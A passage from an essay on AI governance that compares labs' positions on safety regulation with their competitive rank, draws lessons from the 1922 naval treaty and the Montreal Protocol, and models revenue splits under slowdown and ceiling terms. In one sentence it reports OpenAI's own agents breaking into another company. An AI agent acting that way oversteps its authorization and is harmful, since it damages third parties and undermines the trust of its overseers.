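Labs outside the leading American group have mostly opposed binding rules and accepted voluntary ones. Mistral, a French company that publishes the weights of many of its models, argued in 2023 that the European Union's AI Act should regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying models. In 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, joined other European business leaders in asking the EU to delay parts of the act for two years. Days later, Mistral said it would sign the EU's voluntary code of practice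 for general-purpose models. These positions fit a small lab that wants to look responsible but for which fixed compliance costs are a heavy burden.

Chinese developers have not joined the calls to slow down. Berkowitz said in September that nobody in China was having the same kind of moment. Chinese developers are the clearest case of a laggard that has been keeping up, so their rank predicts that they would resist a freeze or a speed limit but welcome a fixed ceiling on computing power. In 2024 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

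Nobody has offered the Chinese labs such a ceiling. Amodei's package would tighten the embargo, so their refusal to join shows only that they dislike terms written to hold them back. They don't reject all restraint, since Zhipu, a Chinese lab, signed the voluntary safety commitments that 16 companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, as did Mistral.

Whether the rules cover developers who publish their weights depends largely on how close to the frontier a lab must be before they apply. Parekh describes Amodei's outline as covering companies "at or near the frontier". In 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months, so a cutoff three months behind the leader would exclude them and a six-month cutoff would include them. A rule that lets a regulator hold a model back is especially awkward for open-weight developers, because nobody can recall weights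 that thousands of people have already downloaded. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* argued that most developers and open-source models should face very little new regulation, which does not hurt OpenAI as long as those models stay behind its own.

### Scorecard

The table covers the positions that a lab's rank lets us predict. It leaves out the July letter and the White House accord, which put about the same burden on leaders and laggards, and Anthropic's position in September, when it was nearly level with OpenAI.

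| Proposal | Lab | Rank at the time | Position | Fits rank? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023: cap at GPT-4's level for six months | OpenAI | First | Did not sign | Yes |
| | Musk | No model yet | Signed | Yes |
| | Google | Behind | Did not sign | No |
| | Anthropic | Behind | Did not sign | No |
| SB 1047, 2024: safety floor for the largest models | OpenAI | Larger than Anthropic and xAI | Opposed | No |
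| | Google | Very large | Opposed | No |
| | Meta | Very large | Opposed | No |
| | Anthropic | Small | Supported after changes | No |
| | Musk | Small | Supported | No |
| September 2026: speed limit with no number | OpenAI | First by about seven weeks | Endorsed | Yes |
| | Google | Behind | Endorsed | No |
| | Musk | Behind | Endorsed | No |
| | Meta | Behind | Rejected | Yes |
| November 2026: cap that lifts with safety | OpenAI | Joint first | Proposed | Yes |
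| | Anthropic | Joint first | Proposed | Yes |
| November 2026: 60 to 90 day wait | Anthropic | Joint first | Proposed | No |

Predictions based on rank are right in 6 of 16 cases. If the companies worried more about SB 1047's penalties than about its fixed costs, the five wrong predictions in the middle become correct, which raises the total to 11.

A rough calculation shows how much the result depends on that one assumption. Suppose a lab driven by rank takes the predicted position 80 per cent of the time, and a lab driven by something else takes it half the time, by chance. Each fit then multiplies the odds in favour of rank by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each misfit multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. With 6 fits and 10 misfits, the odds are about 570 to 1 against rank. With 11 fits and 5 misfits, they are 1.8 to 1 in favour of it. If SB 1047 is left out, they are about 6 to 1 against it.

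None of these odds deserves much trust, because they were calculated as if the 16 positions were independent. The companies answered the same few proposals, read each other's answers and faced the same politicians. If labs took the position their rank predicts 80 per cent of the time, it would take about 16 independent cases, on average, to establish this at odds of 20 to 1. Only four episodes in the record yield a prediction.

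OpenAI's beliefs about the danger and its rank among labs changed over the same period. It turned down a cap in 2023 and proposed one in 2026. In between, its leaders saw their own agents break into another company, which could change anyone's mind about the danger. OpenAI's lead also shrank from about a year to nothing, so it had much less to lose from a cap. Either change could explain the new position. Labs also write many of these proposals themselves and seldom propose something that would ruin them, so few proposals show whether a lab is acting on its beliefs or its rank.

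The closest thing to a fair comparison is between Musk and Zuckerberg in September 2026. Both ran labs that were behind, and both had the money to catch up. Musk, who has put the chance of catastrophe at around 20 per cent, endorsed the slowdown. Zuckerberg, who thought that ordinary incentives would keep AI safe, rejected it. Their beliefs, unlike their rank, predict that difference. But this compares only two men, one of whom spent an hour deciding and gave a three-word answer.

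## Writing terms that leader and laggard can both accept

A drafter can't change what lab heads believe about the danger, but can look for terms they would sign even if they weren't very worried about it. The drafter has to settle five things: what to limit, where to set the limit, how to split the burden, what to give the side that loses, and when to revise. Governments have faced all five before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed each country's naval rank, and it ended when Japan refused to keep accepting its assigned rank. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, gave poorer countries more time and, later, money, and it is still in force.

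### The naval treaty of 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all building battleships they could barely afford. Japan's naval spending rose from 83 million yen in 1914 to 484 million in 1921, about a third of the national budget, according to the naval-history site Navy General Board. Its navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, had planned a fleet of eight battleships and eight battlecruisers, but *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* (Costlow, 2022) quotes him as saying there was "no chance" of building it. *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (1914-1918-online, 2021) explains that Britain could expect to finish third if the race went on. Racing was a poor alternative for all three, so the participation condition was easy to meet.

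The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Japan was allowed 315,000 tons, which made the ratio among the three largest navies 5:5:3, and France and Italy were allowed 175,000 tons each. With a few exceptions, none of the five countries could start building a new capital ship for ten years.

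Japan had wanted 70 per cent of the American total because its navy calculated that it needed that much to win a war in the western Pacific. The American navy had reached much the same figure, so it held out for 60. The difference was 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size allowed. Katō accepted 60 per cent in return for Article XIX, which stopped the three countries from strengthening their bases on many Pacific islands. An American fleet without forward bases would reach Japanese waters weaker, so the clause gave Japan back some of the security it had lost by accepting fewer ships.

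According to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute, the signatories then scrapped ships as promised and cut their naval budgets. But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, so the rivalry shifted to them, and a 1927 conference in Geneva failed to reach an agreement on them. In London in 1930, negotiators allowed Japan almost 70 per cent of American tonnage in the smaller classes of warship combined, but only a little over 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. To soften this, the United States agreed not to finish its last heavy cruisers until 1938, which would leave Japan with 72 per cent of American tonnage in that class in 1935.

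The compromise was a disaster for its supporters in Tokyo. Prime Minister Hamaguchi needed the emperor's help to get it approved. Six weeks later a gunman shot him, and he eventually died of his wounds. Admiral Katō Kanji, who had demanded 70 per cent since 1922, led a faction that gradually stripped the treaty's supporters of influence in the navy.

In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the 1922 treaty. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito called for "the discontinuance of the ratio system". Japan wanted the same upper limit for all the great navies, and according to a report in the newspaper archive Papers Past, Saito offered to discard half of Japan's fleet to get it. Hull (1934) replied for the United States in *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934* that countries should have equal security, which did not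 require equal fleets. In January 1936 Japan's delegates walked out of the next conference, and the treaty lapsed at the end of that year.

The ratio was not the only cause. Oh (2025) reports that Matsudaira, the Japanese ambassador in London, blamed the hostility to the ratio on the American Immigration Act of 1924, which shut out Japanese immigrants. By the mid-1930s governments also saw spending on warships as a way to revive their economies, so a treaty that saved money had lost much of its appeal. Still, the ratio gave Japanese opponents a number to attack, and the treaty had no rule for raising it.

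### The ozone treaty of 1987

The Montreal Protocol limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Rich countries began cutting first. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year got a ten-year grace period, during which they could increase their use (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026*, 2026).

China and India stayed out at first because the grace period only postponed the cost of switching to other chemicals. In London in 1990, the parties created a Multilateral Fund to pay that cost. They set it at $160 million for three years and promised to raise it to $240 million if China and India joined. Both joined within two years. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out less attractive.

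The Montreal Protocol now has 198 parties. Rich countries stopped making CFCs for nearly all uses by 1996, and developing countries did so by 2010. Countries have phased out about 99 per cent of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040.

In 2023 the parties agreed on just under $1 billion for the fund for the next three years, according to IISD's *Ozone Cultivates Synergies to Tackle Environmental Challenges*. A draft report from the Ozone Secretariat estimates that the fund will need between $1.2 billion and $1.7 billion for 2027 to 2029. Near the end of the 2023 talks, some delegations questioned whether contributions were binding, according to EnviroNews Nigeria (2023).

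The Montreal Protocol had advantages that an AI agreement would lack. Making more refrigerant did not turn any country into a great power, and some chemical companies had substitutes to sell. Scientists can also detect CFC emissions by sampling the air, which they can't do for a secret training run. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. Later research traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell.

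### What to limit

The best thing to limit is something that outsiders can count and that labs can't replace with a close substitute. Battleships were easy to count, but navies replaced them with cruisers. Chips are the nearest equivalent for labs, and inspectors could count them in data centres. But as training methods improve, labs get more capability from the same chips, so a limit on chips loosens every year. A limit on capability follows the danger more closely, but labs can keep their best models private for months, and any single score, such as perplexity, leaves something out.

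The first sign of trouble will probably be a jump in spending on something just outside the definition, such as longer training after the stage that the rule measures. The 1922 treaty required each country to tell the others when it started and finished a replacement battleship or aircraft carrier, and to give the ship's dimensions, but it required no such notices for cruisers. A drafter should ask for reports on the likely substitutes from the first day, even if the agreement doesn't limit them.

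### Where to set the level

Starting from what already exists saves a lot of argument. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the 1921 conference by naming the ships that each country should scrap, and his list became the basis for the negotiations. The bargaining then turned to individual ships. Japan succeeded in keeping the *Mutsu* and Britain the *Hood*, and the final text also let the United States finish two more battleships and Britain build two new ones.

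Labs would have the same argument over models "already in training". If labs hurry to start large runs before the counting date, the agreement is already failing. The 1922 treaty avoided part of this problem by counting its ten-year building stop from 12 November 1921, the day Hughes made his speech, three months before the powers signed.

In the 24-month example, a low ceiling hurts the leader and half speed hurts the laggard, so a drafter can combine the two rules to offset these effects. With both labs at half speed, a ceiling a little over 5 months above the leader gives almost exactly the same revenue split as a race. A lower ceiling then favours the laggard and a higher one favours the leader, so the labs can bargain over the ceiling's height.

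### How to split the burden

A fixed ratio is simple and reassures the leader, but it would treat a lagging lab even worse than it treated Japan. A ratio of chips fixes the relative speed of two labs, so the gap between them keeps growing, whereas a ratio of ships holds the relative strength of two fleets constant. Suppose a laggard may use 60 per cent as many research chips as the leader and can copy nothing. By the square-root rule in Gan's papers, it moves at 77 per cent of the leader's speed. If the leader works at half speed, its 6-month lead grows to 8.7 months in two years, and the laggard averages 19 per cent of the revenue, compared with 36 per cent in a race. The 70 per cent ratio that Japan sought would help only a little, raising the laggard to 84 per cent of the leader's speed.

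Objections to a ratio start early and change over time. When France ratified the naval treaty in 1923, it declared that the ratios did not express the importance of each country's interests at sea and could not apply to other kinds of ship. In 1930 Japan was still arguing over whether its ratio should be 60 or 70 per cent, a dispute that negotiators could settle. By 1934 it rejected ratios altogether. A lab that stops asking for a better ratio and starts objecting to ratios in principle will probably leave the agreement.

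The Montreal solution is to let the laggard start later. In the example, the leader drops to half speed at once while the laggard keeps its full speed for a while. A delay of only about 2.6 months restores the racing split, because the laggard gains three quarters of a month on the leader in each month of delay.

The table gives each lab's average share of revenue over the 24 months. The last column shows how high the risk of disaster from racing must be for the lab that loses share to sign, assuming the agreement would remove all of that risk.

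| Terms | Leader's share | Laggard's share | Lab that loses share | Risk it must see in racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 64.2% | 35.8% | Neither | |
| Both at half speed | 71.0% | 29.0% | Laggard | 19% |
| Half speed, starting 2 months later for the laggard | 65.8% | 34.2% | Laggard | 4.5% |
| Half speed, starting 3 months later for the laggard | 63.2% | 36.8% | Leader | 1.5% |
| Half speed, with a ceiling 3 months above the leader | 60.8% | 39.2% | Leader | 5.3% |
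| Half speed, with a ceiling 6 months above the leader | 65.3% | 34.7% | Laggard | 3.1% |

If the agreement removed only half the risk, these thresholds would roughly double. But the reluctant lab would still find half speed with a well-chosen second term much easier to accept than half speed alone.

A laggard whose limits start later could use the grace period to prepare for a race. It might buy far more chips than its customers need, or hold back a finished model until the period ends. It might also keep claiming the grace period after it has caught up. To prevent that, the period could end on a fixed date or when the measured gap falls below a set number of months, whichever comes first. The laggard would then have a reason to hide its progress, so evaluators would need access to its unreleased models.

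### What to pay the side that loses

Compensation can take forms other than money. Katō accepted a promise about island bases, Article XIX, which cost the American treasury nothing. It did constrain the American navy, and some retired admirals complained that it had crippled their ability to defend the Philippines.

A leader could give a laggard chips. In the example, revenue depends only on whose model is better, so extra chips help the laggard only if it is short of them or can rent them out, in which case they are as good as cash. The terms would have to bar the laggard from training on these chips, because that would help it overtake the leader. Inspectors could check compliance in the usage records.

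A licence to sell the leader's model is worth more. In the example, the labs split revenue equally while they offer the same model. Under a freeze, which this laggard dislikes more than any other rule, a free licence for the last 11 of the 24 months would return both labs to their racing shares, with the laggard averaging 36 per cent. The leader should run the model on its own servers rather than hand over the weights, because a laggard with the weights could learn enough to close the gap as soon as the freeze ended.

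Sharing safety research is different because both labs can gain from it. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a commitment to equal safety research that makes cooperation safer but leaves cheating just as dangerous. If the commitment cuts the risk under cooperation from 10 per cent to 6.8 per cent, each side's payoff from cooperating rises from 2.5 to 2.6, while the payoff from racing stays at 1. The minimum warning time the agreement needs to hold falls from 6.89 months to 5.44. Even if inspections cost 27 per cent more, the agreement would last longer than one without the commitment.

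Shared safety research can't replace a speed limit. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, labs that are free to choose their speed race faster when safety research becomes more productive, cancelling 26 to 34 per cent of the resulting reduction in risk.

Compensation tends to fail when the side providing it loses interest, usually after the other side has already made its sacrifice. Warning signs include late chip deliveries, safety results that a lab publishes only after they are no longer useful, and disputes over whether contributions are binding, like the one over ozone contributions in 2023.

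### When to revise

The naval treaty was to run until the end of 1936 and then continue until a member country gave two years' notice. One country's departure ended it for everyone. Two years' notice gives the others time to respond, but that is a long time in AI, longer than the pause can last in Gan's main example. The treaty also required a conference after eight years to consider technical developments.

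Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten limits on chemicals that the protocol already covers, and these adjustments take effect automatically. Amendments, which can add new chemicals, need ratification. Labs could similarly let an agency move a ceiling within a range fixed in advance, but require every lab's consent for a new kind of limit. The range matters because a lab that signed a ceiling 6 months above the leader might never have signed one only 2 months above.

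Labs have a reason to look strong just before a review. A lab that expects the kind of concession OPEC made to Iran will exceed its limit. If several labs release their best models in the month before a review, or suddenly report higher computing needs, they are competing over the review as well.

### A combined offer

An offer to the two labs in the example could have these terms:

- Both labs work at half speed for 24 months.
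- Neither may go more than 6 months beyond the leader's present level.
- Both do the same amount of safety research and share the results.
- In the first year the leader gives the laggard chips worth 2.2 per cent of the two labs' combined yearly revenue.
- An agency reviews the ceiling at month 12, and a lab that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice.

The leader makes half a month of progress each month, so it reaches the ceiling at month 12. By then the laggard has made 7.5 months of progress and is 4.5 months behind. The leader averages 74.0 per cent of the revenue over this first year. It then has to stop, while the laggard closes the remaining gap at 0.625 months a month and draws level after another 7.2 months. During that stretch the leader averages 60.9 per cent. For the last 4.8 months each lab gets 50. The leader's average over the whole period is

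(12 × 74.0 + 7.2 × 60.9 + 4.8 × 50) / 24 = 65.3 per cent.

That leaves the laggard with 34.7 per cent, 1.1 points less than it would get by racing. The chips make up the difference, since 2.2 per cent of one year's revenue is 1.1 per cent of two years' revenue. Both labs then earn what they would have earned in a race, and both gain from any reduction in the danger.

For the first 16 months the laggard earns less than it would in a race, and after that it earns more, because its gains come from the leader waiting at the ceiling. The leader therefore has a strong reason to leave at month 12. It averages 56.5 per cent in the second year if it stays, and 64.5 per cent if it leaves and both labs race. The 12 months' notice prevents an early exit by binding the leader until the end. A deposit of at least 8 per cent of a year's combined revenue, which a lab would forfeit by leaving early, would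 have the same effect. The notice should not apply once inspectors have confirmed that a rival is cheating, or the honest lab would have to wait while the other pulled ahead.

The offer is also based on the assumption that the laggard is catching up. If the laggard instead makes only 0.75 months of progress for each month of the leader's, the leader averages 76.6 per cent under the offer, before paying for the chips, compared with 85.3 per cent in a race. It would then sign only if it thought racing carried a risk of at least 10 per cent. A leader that thinks it is pulling away and a laggard that thinks it is catching up could both reject the same offer because each expects to lose by it.

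The leader and laggard can sign without settling this argument. At month 12 the gap would be 4.5 months if the laggard was right and 7.5 if the leader was right. The review could keep the ceiling if the gap had narrowed and raise it if the gap had widened. A leader that was pulling away could then continue at half speed, losing 3.7 points instead of 8.7, and the laggard would still be better off than in the race. The clause works only if the evaluators can measure the gap to within a month or so, which public tests can barely do.

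If customers care less about quality, so that the 0.2 in the share formula becomes Gan's 0.075, the laggard's shortfall before the chips shrinks to about half a point, but the direction is the same. I trust the direction more than any of the sizes.

Profit also depends on costs. Suppose again that the two labs earn 100 a year between them, and that the leader spends 38.5 of it on research and the laggard 11.5. By the square-root rule, half speed needs only a quarter of the computing power, which would save the leader about 29 a year and the laggard nearly 9. These savings are much larger than the chips in the offer. On profit alone, both labs would prefer plain half speed to racing, as long as slower progress didn't shrink the market. Requiring them to spend the savings on the shared safety research would remove this profit motive for slowing down and give customers and regulators less reason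 to suspect a cartel.

### What labs may agree among themselves

Competition authorities have good reason to scrutinize an agreement like this. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites 2025 Justice Department guidance under which US authorities weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting case by case. This approach probably helps shared safety research more than a common speed limit, and payments between rivals least of all. The paper also cites the law firm Crowell & Moring's view that even the regular standards meetings under the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns.

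Amodei was still asking for a limited antitrust exemption on 30 November 2026. Without one, it is safer for a government to impose the speed limit and the ceiling by law, because companies may lobby together for a law and obeying it is not collusion. The labs would then need to agree among themselves only on the safety research, and a public fund could provide the chips, as one provides the money for the ozone treaty.
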